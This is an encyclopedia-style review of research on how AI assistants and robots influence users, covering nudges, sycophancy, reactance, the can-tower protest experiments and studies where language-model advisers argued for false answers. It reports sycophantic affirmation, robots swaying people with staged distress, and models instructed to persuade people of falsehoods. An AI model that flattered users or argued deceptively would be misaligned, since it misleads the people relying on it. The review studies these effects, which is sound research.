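# Persuasive and nudging AI assistants: whether people heed an assistant that contradicts them, and when such influence is acceptable

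## How an assistant can influence the person using it

An AI assistant is a program, voice device or robot that converses with a person and helps with tasks or decisions. Since about 2023 most assistants have run on large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. People ask them about spreadsheets and recipes, but also about diets, purchases and family quarrels, where a reply can change what the person thinks or does. Researchers in human-robot interaction, psychology and behavioural economics measure how strong this influence is, while philosophers, lawmakers and the companies that build assistants debate how much of it is acceptable. Both groups take much of their vocabulary from older work on human persuasion and public policy, and some of those terms need adjusting to describe conversations with a machine.

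### One request, seven replies

Suppose a user's sister misses their mother's seventieth birthday dinner, texting an hour beforehand that her son has a fever. The user drafts a reply telling the sister that she has never cared about anyone but herself and need not come at Christmas, then asks an assistant to polish it. The assistant could respond in at least seven ways.

| Reply | What the assistant writes |
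|---|---|
| Comply | A tidier, sharper version of the message and nothing else |
| Affirm | "You have every right to be furious. She has let you down." The polished message follows. |
| Object | "I think sending this would be a mistake. Her son was ill, and the message accuses her of never caring." |
| Ask | "What do you want to happen after she reads it?" |
| Propose a delay | "I can polish it now, or save it so that you can look at it again tomorrow." |
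| Cite other people | "Most people who write to a sister or brother in anger wait a day before sending. Shall I polish it?" |
| Frighten | "Families have stopped speaking for decades over one message. Picture your mother's next birthday with an empty chair. Shall I polish it?" |

Even plain compliance has some influence, since a well-turned insult may be more tempting to send than a clumsy one.

### Persuading and nudging

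An *objection* is an assistant's statement that the user's belief, plan or past action is mistaken or wrong. *Persuasion* is broader and covers any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* describes an ideal case of rational persuasion, in which a person believes she has reasons for her choice, those reasons do support it, and she acts because of them. The objection about the feverish child is meant to come close to this ideal.

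The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the term *nudge* its standard definition in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They use "choice architecture" to mean how a choice is presented, including the number, order and wording of the options and what happens if the person does nothing. A nudge is any feature of that architecture that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing anyone's economic incentives. It must also take little effort or money to avoid.

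The offer to save the draft until tomorrow meets these conditions, because the user can answer "now" and lose nothing. So does the remark about what most people do. Sunstein counts information about how similar people behave as a nudge, along with reminders and warnings. Under this broad definition, the objection might also be a nudge, as a kind of warning, and the two categories overlap. *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, by Sunstein, separates "educative" nudges, such as warnings and reminders, from "architectural" ones, such as automatic enrolment in a savings plan. An assistant can use either kind. A warning about the sister's feelings works only if the user takes it in, whereas a preselected "Save for tomorrow" button could influence a user who had barely read the reply.

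A *linguistic nudge* is a nudge carried by wording alone. In *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans*, Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers (2024) placed a short statement before a question about how willing the listener was to do something. Some statements gave a fact, for instance that an electric car costs less to maintain. Others appealed to pride in being a responsible citizen or to fear of pesticides. The last two replies to the angry user likewise put a comparison or a frightening picture before the question, and they leave every option open. Whether the frightening version is also *manipulation*, roughly a wrongful influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgement, depends on which of several disputed definitions one accepts.

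*Sludge* is friction that makes a choice harder, such as a long form, a waiting period, or a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to end. Thaler's editorial *Nudge, not sludge* (2018) introduced the word for nudging toward bad ends, and other writers have since defined it differently. *What is sludge?* (Newall, 2022) compares these definitions. Sunstein includes friction that helps people by stopping a rash act, while Shahab and Lades include only friction that stands in the way of something beneficial. If the assistant withheld the polished message until the next morning, Sunstein could call the delay useful sludge, but for Shahab and Lades it would be sludge only if sending the message at once would have been beneficial. Newall would rather drop the link with friction and use the word for any technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgement. This would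 include the frightening reply if it scared the user out of sending a message that, on reflection, they had good reason to send.

### Steering, flattering and pushing too hard

Withholding the message overnight could also be *paternalistic*. Under the strict analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one party acts paternalistically toward another by interfering with their liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because it believes this will make them better off. An overnight lock might satisfy all three conditions if its purpose were to spare the user regret, but it would fail the last one if its purpose were to protect the sister. Economists make the same distinction when they call a cost that people impose on others an *externality* and a cost that they impose on their future selves an *internality*.

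Suggesting a delay doesn't interfere with anyone, so under the strict definition it isn't paternalism. Thaler and Sunstein still call their programme "libertarian paternalism" because it preserves people's options while aiming to make them better off as they themselves judge it. This looser sense of paternalism, steering people for their own good whether or not they asked for it, suits assistants better because an assistant can seldom compel anyone. If it withholds a polished version of a message, for example, the user can still send the rough one.

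*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions when that isn't warranted. Researchers test for it in quite different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists several: agreeing with false factual claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their political views, and leaving the framing of a request for advice unchallenged. A popular definition, which *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) credits to Sharma and colleagues, contrasts answers that match the user's beliefs with truthful ones. This works well for questions that have a correct answer. For questions where no one can look up the answer, such as whether the user is right to be furious, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) offers the term *social sycophancy*, which means affirming the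 user's actions, perspective and self-image.

Deciding what is "warranted" is hard because the assistant has heard only one side, and the sister may really have let the family down many times. Experimenters often avoid this problem by comparing styles of reply instead of judging each quarrel. An affirming assistant supports the user's view, a neutral one sets out several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one questions the view and argues against it. If users of an affirming assistant end up surer of themselves than users of a challenging one, the affirmation may have raised their confidence or the challenge may have lowered it. Experimenters need a neutral version to distinguish these effects.

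An assistant that challenges a user can provoke *reactance*, a motivational state in which a person feels an urge to resist pressure. *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes the theory as four steps in causal order: people believe that they are free to choose, something threatens that freedom, the threat produces reactance, and they try to restore the freedom. An attempt at persuasion can itself be the threat. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* notes that people may feel a threat to their freedom to hold a position, to change it, or to avoid taking one at all. A user who is told "You must not send this" about an insulting message may send it straight away, perhaps with a worse insult added, without having found any fault in the assistant's reasons. Because the user is resisting pressure rather than disagreeing with the reasons, a gentler wording of the same reasons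 might avoid this reaction.

An average effect can also mask reactance. If an assistant's objection stops fifteen users from sending a message and provokes ten others into sending one they would otherwise have held back, the net effect is five fewer messages sent.

### Four things a study can measure

*Heeding* an assistant means changing one's judgement, intention or conduct in the direction of its objection or advice. These are separate outcomes, and conduct splits again according to who does the recording:

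- **Judgement:** does the user now think the message unfair?
- **Intention:** does the user plan not to send it?
- **Reported action:** a week later, does the user say that they did not send it?
- **Observed action:** does the phone's message log, or the sister, confirm this?

The following numbers are invented. A hundred users receive the plain polished message and another hundred receive the objection.

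| Outcome | Compliance | Objection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the message unfair | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Intends not to send it | 25 | 37 | 12 |
| Reports not having sent it | 24 | 31 | 7 |
| Did not send it, according to the log | 20 | 22 | 2 |

A change at one step may not carry through to the next. A user may accept that the message is unfair but still intend to send it, because they care more about showing their sister how angry they are than about being fair. Another may intend not to send it, then do so after seeing a photograph of her at a restaurant that week. A third may send a shortened version and sincerely tell the researchers that they didn't send the message. Some people also give the answer they think the researchers want.

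Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, describe intentions as self-instructions and distinguish wanting a goal from planning an act. "I want to get on better with my sister" is a goal intention. "I will ring her on Sunday" is a behavioural intention, which a researcher can check against what happens on Sunday. The measures of intention and behaviour have to match, because a question about getting on better is a poor guide to whether a phone call took place. In the theories that Conner and Norman review, an intention predicts behaviour only if it stays unchanged until the time to act.

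An assistant can also change what a user does without changing what the user thinks. A user who accepts the offer to save the draft may forget about it by morning, leaving the message unsent even though their opinion of the sister hasn't changed. A study that measured only judgement would miss this effect.

### Comparing groups

The invented table includes a column for users who got plain compliance because anger tends to fade, and some users would have kept the message back whatever the assistant wrote. These users are the *control group*, and their column shows how many did so. Haynes, Service and colleagues explain the logic in *Test, Learn, Adapt*, a guide to policy trials, using the example of a back-to-work scheme. If the economy improves, more people find jobs with or without the scheme. People who volunteer for it may also be keener to work than those who don't, which makes the scheme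 look better than it is. This second problem is called *selection bias*. Studies of assistants are prone to it, since a user who picks a frank assistant over an agreeable one may already have doubts about the message.

*Random assignment* deals with both problems. Haynes and colleagues imagine a lottery that assigns 2,000 people who qualify for the scheme, half to the new programme and half to the usual support. The two groups are then about equal in keenness and economic luck, apart from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow. With only a hundred users in each group, a difference of 2 in the message log could easily arise even if the objection had no effect. Researchers usually call a result "statistically significant" when a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than one time in twenty if there were no real effect.

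That threshold gives some protection against flukes, but only if researchers do not search for them. Someone who tests four independent outcomes has about a 19 percent chance of at least one "significant" result even when there is no real effect. The risk is lower when the outcomes are as closely related as the four above. *Preregistration* limits the temptation to report only the outcome that worked. According to *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, researchers who preregister fix the design and analysis in advance, post the plan where others can find it before they see any outcomes, and report every analysis they planned. A vague plan helps less because, as *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* points out, a more specific prediction makes the test more severe.

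### Reading the size of an effect

In the invented log, the share of users who held back rises from 20 to 22 percent, an increase of 2 *percentage points*. To get the *relative change*, Eurostat's *Percentage change* divides the new figure by the old one, subtracts 1 and multiplies by 100, which gives 10 percent here. (Eurostat compares two dates; in an experiment, the control group's figure serves as the old one.) The share who sent the message falls from 80 to 78 percent, a relative drop of only 2.5 percent. All three figures are correct, so a headline writer could use any of them.

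Judgements on a rating scale need another measure. Suppose that users rate how far they were in the right, from 1 to 7, and that the average is 5.0 after compliance and 4.4 after an objection. Whether 0.6 is a lot depends on how widely people's answers vary anyway. *Cohen's d*, the commonest *standardised effect size*, divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread of answers around their average:

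d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ pooled standard deviation

A "pooled" standard deviation combines the spread of both groups. With a standard deviation of 1.5, d is 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.4. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user from the compliance group would feel more in the right than a randomly chosen user from the objection group about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

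By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that an intervention with a d of only 0.1 would matter greatly if it reliably reduced suicides. The value of d can also mislead when the same people give ratings before and after talking to an assistant. Researchers may then divide the average shift by the spread of the individual changes, which is often smaller than the spread of the ratings. If the two sets of ratings correlate at 0.8, the same shift of 0.6 points gives a d of about 0.63 instead of 0.4.

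### When a person plays the machine

Many experiments with talking robots use a *Wizard of Oz* set-up, in which a hidden person operates all or part of a machine that participants believe is autonomous. This lets researchers study conversations that the machine could not manage alone. If the operator follows a fixed script, every participant hears the same objection. The operator's freedom varies. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations*, Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira (2026) built one control screen with ten permanent buttons, including "agree", "disagree" and one for raising another viewpoint. In another version, the operator wore a virtual-reality headset and spoke through the robot in their own voice, while the robot's face copied their expressions.

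Small details can expose the pretence. *Considerations for Minimizing Data Collection Biases for Eliciting Natural Behavior* (2023) describes a pilot in which participants still seemed to suspect the researchers even though random clicks masked the operator's real key presses. The team then built a nearly silent remote control with soft rubber keys, which the researcher worked from inside a pocket. If the pretence succeeds, participants may leave believing that robots can do more than they can. *Ethical Challenges in the Human-Robot Interaction Field* (2021) warns that people may lose trust when later robots fall short, and notes that the field has no standard practice for handling the deception.

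## Robots and voice assistants that object to an order

*How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior* (Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, 2014) reports experiments on whether a robot could talk a person out of a command. At Tufts University in the early 2010s, students ordered a small humanoid robot to knock down three towers of aluminium cans, and the robot protested about one of them. Briggs and Scheutz measured whether students heeded the protest by checking whether that tower was still standing at the end.

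Each student first watched the robot place the last can on the red tower, raise its arms and say it was very proud of its work. The student had to topple at least one tower, but was told that knocking down more cans would test the robot more fully. An experimenter then left the room and controlled the robot remotely, using the Wizard of Oz method.

In the first experiment, ten students commanded a robot that always obeyed. Ten others commanded a robot that protested when told to knock down the red tower. It answered the first order with "Look, I just built the red tower!" and the second with "But I worked really hard on it!" At the third order it said "Please, no!", knelt, lowered its head into its hand and made sobbing noises. At the fourth it gave in and walked slowly towards the tower with its head down.

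All ten students with the obedient robot toppled the red tower, compared with six of the ten who heard the protest. Eight of those ten sent the protesting robot to a different tower, though some later came back to the red one. The other two had left the red tower until last and had no alternative. Briggs and Scheutz tested only for a difference in the direction they expected, and by that test chance alone would produce such a gap about 4 times in 100. If gaps in the opposite direction were also counted, the figure would be about 9 in 100, too high to meet the usual threshold for statistical significance.

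They then tested 13 more students with the protesting robot, and eight spared the tower. (The article's discussion implies seven, but only eight fits its printed averages.) One of the eight never ordered the robot to topple the red tower and so never heard the protest, according to a footnote in the first report, Briggs and Scheutz's *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* (2012). In a third experiment, a second robot watched the first one build the tower, then took the orders and protested on the builder's behalf. Seven of 14 students spared the tower.

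Students were less comfortable giving the order when the robot protested. In the first experiment, they rated their comfort in ordering it to destroy the red tower on a scale from 1 to 9, and the average was 5.0 if the robot protested and 8.5 if it obeyed. One student joked about being "marginally more susceptible to robotic emotional manipulation" than expected. A few who had toppled the tower wrote that they wouldn't do it again. Others had tried to bargain, and one offered to help rebuild the tower, although the briefing listed only four commands that the robot understood.

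### A different body, and no voice

Students may have given way because the robot looked a little like a person. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* (Briggs, Gessell and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 27 students. The humanoid built the tower, and each student then commanded a different robot, either another humanoid or a wheeled iRobot Create, which has no arms. A year later, *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz) tested whether the voice mattered. Half of its 42 students saw the protest as text on a laptop, with a crying emoticon in place of the sobs.

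| Experiment | Protesting robot | Students | Spared the red tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None (robot obeyed) | 10 | 0 |
| First | Humanoid builder, aloud | 10 | 4 |
| Second | Humanoid builder, aloud | 13 | 8 |
| Third | Humanoid onlooker, aloud | 14 | 7 |
| Appearance | Humanoid onlooker, aloud | 13 | 4 |
| Appearance | Wheeled onlooker, aloud | 14 | 3 |
| Speech or writing | Humanoid builder, aloud | 21 | 8 |
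| Speech or writing | Humanoid builder, in writing | 21 | 11 |

Across all the protest groups, 45 of 106 students spared the tower. Some did so when the protester had no human shape, when it had no voice, and when it was pleading for another robot's work, so the protester doesn't need to look human, speak or be the builder. The samples are too small to show whether these features make a difference. Students spared the tower 14 percentage points more often after the written protest than after the spoken one, but a rough 95 percent interval runs from 16 points less often to 44 points more. Among groups that heard much the same spoken protest from the builder, the share of students who spared the tower ranged from 38 to 62 percent, a wider spread than either difference the follow-ups set out to measure.

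Briggs and colleagues suggest that speech may deter people slightly more than writing, although their own counts tend in the opposite direction. They also assigned students to speech or writing by alternating days instead of at random. Only ten students in the whole series commanded a robot that didn't protest, so the evidence that protest works at all depends heavily on those ten.

Briggs and colleagues favour the idea that people respond to the robot's stated reason for objecting, but the follow-ups did not test this either. They acknowledge that they had no group in which the robot refused without giving a reason, so a simple "I would rather not" might have saved just as many towers.

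### Persuasion, pity or doubt about the task

If the protest worked as moral persuasion, students should have come to think that toppling the tower would be wrong. The researchers didn't ask about this directly, but they did ask how comfortable students felt giving the order. In the early experiments, students who spared the tower were no less comfortable than those who went through with the order.

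Pity is a better-supported explanation, at least where the robot sobbed aloud or spoke of another robot's hard work. Of the six students in the appearance study who explained why they had left a tower standing, five mentioned guilt, unease or the robot's distress. In the comparison of speech and writing, four of the six who gave a reason after a spoken protest mentioned the emotional display. Only one of 11 did so after a written protest, and the other ten cited the robot's reluctance. Yet participants left at least as many towers standing after the written protest, so pity can't be the whole explanation.

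"Reluctance" is hard to interpret. A student might respect the robot's objection as they would a colleague's, or might take it as a hint about what the experimenters wanted. The instructions left room for that doubt, since toppling one tower was enough to succeed. In the appearance study, students who spared the red tower were much less likely to think the robot was "supposed to" knock it down (3.9 against 7.7 on a nine-point scale). However, they gave these ratings afterwards and may have been justifying what they had done. One student stopped because they believed the robot would never obey, not because of morals or pity.

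Students' beliefs about the robot's mind explain less about whether they spared the tower than one might expect. In the second experiment, students who toppled the tower were more likely to suspect, correctly, that the robot was remotely controlled. But in the third experiment, the onlooker robot struck students as more autonomous than the builder had, and they didn't spare its friend's tower significantly more often.

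Moral persuasion would also require people to accept a robot as a source of moral advice. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, recruited 555 people to read about a repairman in a coal mine who can divert a runaway train, killing one miner to save four. He asks an assistant, either a human or a robot, what to do. The researchers excluded nearly two-fifths of those who read about the robot because they rejected the idea that a robot could deserve blame. The remaining participants rated the robot lower than the human for moral trustworthiness (3.7 against 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 7) but about the same for competence. They also blamed it more for its advice. Participants were judging an adviser in a story, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have followed the advice, but it does suggest that people may give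 less weight to a robot's moral objections than to its practical ones.

### What later work adds

The can-tower studies are early work with students at one university and robots that followed a short script. Later experiments on compliance with robots have had mixed results. *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks* found no clear effect of appearance, but *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) cites an experiment in which people complied more with a robot security guard if they perceived it as human-like. Findings on authority also conflict, with one experiment finding more compliance with an authoritative robot and another finding less. None of these results establish how voice or human likeness affects trust in an assistant's factual advice.

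Robots that run on generative models can now argue without a script. In *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025), participants divided resources among several options, and a robot suggested moving some to the option that had the least. They complied in 22 of 36 attempts, but their ratings before and after showed no sign that their attitudes to the topics had changed. This is another reason not to assume that people who spared the tower when a robot objected had changed their minds.

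Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, tested how the wording of an objection affects people's reactions. They asked 158 people to imagine having a plan that went against advice they had accepted, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. A chatbot then corrected them in one of three styles. The direct version told them what they should not do, the polite one asked whether they had considered an alternative, and the third let slip its disapproval before correcting itself ("a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase"). People found the polite chatbot the most persuasive and the least threatening to their freedom, though some found its politeness dull. It also made them less angry than the direct one, by a standardised difference of 0.70, as reactance theory predicts. However, the participants were rating messages about plans that weren't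 their own.

People may accept an objection more easily if it comes with another way to reach the goal. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) collected ratings of a robot's possible replies to unsafe orders, such as lifting a crate too heavy for it. People trusted the robot most when it refused but offered an alternative, such as fetching a trolley, but rated it as more empathetic when it expressed worry. The can-tower robot never suggested knocking down something else, although most students thought of that themselves.

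### Comments on a restaurant order

The robot in the tower experiments objected on its own behalf or another robot's. An assistant more often has reason to object for the user's sake. *Hey Genie, You Got Me Thinking about My Menu Choices!* (Dubiel, Leiva and colleagues, 2024) tested this with "Food Genie", a voice assistant secretly operated by a researcher. Thirty people at the University of Luxembourg each ordered three imaginary three-course meals, choosing between two dishes for every course. During one order, the assistant made no comment. During another, it remarked, unasked, that a dish the person had just chosen was high in cholesterol. During the other, it waited until the end, offered feedback and, if the person agreed, said that a dish was high in salt. After either comment, it asked whether the person would like to reconsider.

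Both comments made people listen to the menu again and reconsider their choices significantly more often than silence did. Asking permission before commenting made no significant difference. In interviews, 20 of the 30 participants said the feedback had made them reconsider. After the comment made without permission, they took about 0.7 seconds longer to answer the question about reconsidering. However, the silent version always came first, so some of the extra relistening could be due to growing familiarity with the system.

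The comments seem to have made people think again, but whether they changed what people ordered is less clear. Dubiel and colleagues write in their introduction that people changed dishes more often after either comment, but in their results they conclude that the unasked comment aroused curiosity without leading to different selections. The test they give there compares the two kinds of comment with each other (p = .153), so it can't show whether people changed dishes more often after a comment than after none.

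On an 11-point scale of appropriateness, participants rated the unasked comment one point lower than silence. They rated the comment made with permission about 0.7 points lower than silence, a difference that could be due to chance. Eleven people called the feedback patronising or unwelcome, and one described the reaction as "Who are you to be telling me that?" When asked which commenting style they preferred, 11 participants chose the one that sought permission, nine saw no difference and none chose the unasked one.

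Yet *Are you sure you want to order that?* (Dubiel, Bongard and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper on the same kind of experiment, reported that people found the unasked comment *more* appropriate. Timing may partly explain the conflicting results. The assistant asked permission only after the order was complete, and one participant likened its comment to an afterthought. The design can't separate the effect of asking permission from the effect of speaking late.

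One participant who ignored the assistant's advice about salt felt guilty because the voice sounded like a real person's. Dubiel and colleagues report that some people followed the advice so as not to upset the assistant, so even sensible advice can work partly through pity.

### Who has the last word

The user of Food Genie could always keep the dish, and the students at Tufts could always insist. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, ask when a machine should allow this. They want a machine that refuses an order to give its reasons, and they let the user override some refusals but not others:

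| Ground for refusing | Example | Can the user override? |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | There is no food in the house for a sandwich | No |
| Unsafe for the user | A surgeon wants to try a risky approach | Yes |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | An industrial robot could injure nearby workers | No |
| Unsafe for the machine | A taxi would damage itself by driving off-road | In an emergency |
| Unethical, antisocial or illegal | A passenger wants an illegal U-turn | Yes |
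| Inefficient | Another robot is due to clean up the spill | In an emergency |

They keep the override because machines make mistakes and because they see even autonomous machines as tools that extend a person's will. Users who insist on an order must show that they have the authority to give it and must accept liability for the result. If the machine's objection is ethical or legal, they must also argue the point with it. Nearby workers are different because they can't consent to the risk.

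That last argument is a good one, but it applies to more cases than the table allows. Another of the paper's examples is an assistant that refuses to send phishing emails because doing so is immoral. The user could override this because it is an ethical refusal, yet the people who receive the emails haven't consented, and the sender's liability won't return their money straight away. Slavkovik and colleagues are also inconsistent about danger to the user. They would let a surgeon overrule a cautious robot, but they say that a blind person should not be able to overrule a robot guide dog that sees a car running a red light. The surgeon may know something that the robot doesn't, whereas the blind person doesn't know that the car is coming.

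This difference helps to explain what a protest can achieve when the user has the last word. It can supply a missing fact, and a user who wants to cross the road safely then has no reason to insist. It can also slow down someone who already knows the facts. Briggs and Scheutz argued in 2012 that an operator whose robot flatly refuses may reach the same goal by other means, and that one with an override may use it flippantly unless something makes them hesitate. Their robot did make people hesitate, but under easy conditions. The students lost nothing by sparing the red tower, since toppling another one was enough to meet the minimum, and 61 of the 106 assigned a protesting robot knocked the red tower down anyway.

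## Assistants that contradict a user's factual answer

Quiz questions have correct answers, unlike the question of whether a robot's tower should stay up, so researchers can check whether people who give way to an assistant move towards the truth or towards whatever answer it gave.

In *Trust Me on This One*, Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers (2021) gave 163 people an online quiz of 20 general-knowledge questions. After each answer, an "AI assistant" gave a prewritten hint, and people could then change their answer. The hints never confirmed the first choice, and some were true but misleading. When people correctly answered that the Olympic flag has five rings, the assistant told them that the rings represent the continents, of which there are seven. On the question of which planet is third from the sun, it replied "I think the answer is incorrect" even to people who had picked Earth.

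People changed 19.4 percent of their answers when the hints appeared as text, 23.1 percent when a robotic voice read them, and 30.0 percent when an actor's voice did. Only the difference between text and the actor's voice was statistically significant. Across the three groups, 89 percent of people changed at least one answer.

These figures include corrections as well as new mistakes, so they don't show how often the hints misled people. Some people might also have changed their minds on a second look without any hint, though a later experiment suggests that this explains few of the changes. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then listened to an AI recommendation. They switched diagnosis in 45.7 percent of trials when the recommendation contradicted them, but in only 1.2 percent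 when it agreed. Agreement may have settled some doubts, so the rate with no recommendation could be higher than 1.2 percent. The researchers, who aren't medical professionals, wrote the cases and didn't designate any diagnosis as correct, so the experiment can't show whether people respond differently when the contradiction is right.

### An adviser with a record of being wrong

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly. Students first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to say whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size on day five or day nine. The correct answer is day nine.

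Each student then discussed five of the questions in a text chat with an "advisor". The advisor was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model. The researchers told it to argue for whichever answer they assigned and allowed it to make things up. In the students' instructions, they warned only that the advisor might not always be correct.

The first four chats were practice trials, which gave the advisor a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some students and never with others. It agreed with the student's answer in two practice trials and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth and final chat, it always disagreed, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer. Some students saw the correct answer after every chat, while others got no feedback.

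The advisor faced its hardest task in an experiment with 420 students. The final question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 percent on average, so the advisor always had to argue for a false answer. About half of the students chatted with the advisor, and the rest saw a static one-line hint that the other answer was correct. After a chat, 42 percent adopted the false answer, compared with 17 percent after a hint. If students that confident had switched at random, about 3 percent would have adopted it.

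The advisor's track record made a large difference, but only if students got feedback. The table gives the percentage who adopted the false answer in the final trial.

| What the student got | Advisor right in all four practice trials | Advisor wrong in all four |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, with feedback | 67 | 21 |
| Chat, no feedback | 38 | 48 |
| Hint, with feedback | 25 | 6 |
| Hint, no feedback | 19 | 16 |

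Among the students who got no feedback, the gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be due to chance. These students could still recognize some bad arguments. When the advisor disagreed with them in the practice chats, they accepted 81 percent of its true answers and 48 percent of its false ones. But they didn't become warier of an advisor that kept defending false answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

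They also conclude that people start out trusting an AI adviser and lose that trust when they see it fail. The table only partly fits this conclusion. Of the students who had seen the adviser proved right four times, 67 percent accepted its falsehood, compared with 38 percent of those who had an equally accurate adviser but received no feedback. Feedback protects people from a bad adviser, but it can make them more likely to accept a good adviser's first mistake.

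### How sure the user was

In two earlier experiments, the final trial used a question the student felt unsure about, and the advisor argued for the truth about half the time. Without feedback, 88 to 90 percent of students switched, whatever the advisor's record. With feedback, 61 percent still switched to the answer of an advisor that had just been wrong four times in a row. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, so a low opinion of an assistant doesn't necessarily stop people from heeding it. However, people this unsure would switch about 40 percent of the time by chance.

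On these questions, the advisor was not clearly more persuasive when it argued for the truth. In the experiment with feedback, it persuaded 82 percent of students when arguing for a falsehood and 76 percent when arguing for the truth, a difference that could be due to chance. People who are unsure seem to follow an assistant that contradicts them about as readily when it is wrong as when it is right.

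True answers had a larger advantage among more confident people. From all four of their experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50 percent confident and about 17 points among those who were 90 percent confident. The difference arose mainly because people who were right and sure of it were harder to mislead. But confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong.

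The fourth experiment, with 386 adults recruited online, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. When adviser and participant disagreed in the first chat, GPT-5 persuaded the participant 83 percent of the time and human advisers 50 percent. In the final trials, human advisers succeeded 65 percent of the time when arguing for the correct answer and 33 percent when arguing for a wrong one. The gap for GPT-5 was smaller, 78 against 63 percent, and narrowly missed statistical significance. The human advisers were ordinary participants arguing for randomly assigned answers, often ones they had rejected themselves, so a physics teacher might have been more persuasive.

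Participants in all four experiments earned nothing for correct answers, and the researchers recorded their answers immediately after each chat. People might be more careful when a mistake has consequences for them, and they might return to their old answer after a few days.

### Arguing against the experts

People who can't check an assistant's claims themselves may still be able to compare them with an expert's opinion. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) invented a city that plans to build a flood barrier. Experts described the project's risks and recommended a budget to cover them, which would leave less money for other public services. The 407 participants, all from the United Kingdom, approved or rejected this budget. They then questioned a GPT-5.4 assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks.

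Between 54 and 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget switched to rejecting it, depending on the assistant's style. Only 9.5 percent of those who had first rejected it switched to approving it.

This result doesn't quite show that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, though Yazan and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. The experts made their case once and never got to reply, whereas the assistant had the last word, answered questions and ended its replies by encouraging people to reconsider the budget. A human critic with the same advantages might have done just as well. The experiment also can't show whether people were wrong to switch, because neither the experts nor the assistant had a correct answer.

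The plainest assistant lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Adding greetings, praise and emojis reduced this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, and so did explaining the arguments through the person's job or hobbies. An assistant that did both was about as persuasive as the plain one. None of these changes detectably affected the decision.

### Liking an assistant and following it

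Sidney Scott-Sharoni also found that a more likeable assistant could have less influence, in four experiments for a doctorate. Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Sidney Scott-Sharoni* (2025) summarises them. People preferred a humanlike voice agent to a robotic one, but they didn't follow it more:

- In a trivia quiz, the more humanlike people thought the agent was, the less they changed their answers to match its own.
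- In moral choices, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges you, people conformed less to the humanlike agent than to the robotic one.
- In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, people cooperated less with the humanlike agent. Some retaliated even at a cost to their own score.
- In a simulated self-driving car, compliance varied with the agent, its driving style and the situation.

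Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn't Try to Be Your Friend* (2025), a news article about the same research, attributes the pattern to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. It advises developers to prefer robotic agents where safety depends on people complying. The driving task was the closest to such a situation, but its results were mixed and give this advice little support.

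Schreuter and colleagues, by contrast, got the most changed answers with a human voice. The studies differ in what they compared and what they measured:

| Study | Task | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schreuter and colleagues | General-knowledge quiz | Text, robotic voice or actor's voice | More changed answers with the actor than with text; no significant difference between the voices |
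| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Choosing a diagnosis | Flat or expressive synthetic voice | No detectable difference in switching |
| Georgia Tech | Trivia quiz | How humanlike people thought the agent was | Fewer changed answers at higher ratings |
| Georgia Tech | Moral choices | Robotic or humanlike agent | Less conformity to the humanlike agent |
| Yazan and colleagues | Approving a public budget | Neutral or warm text | Smaller shift in confidence from warmth alone; no detectable effect on decisions |

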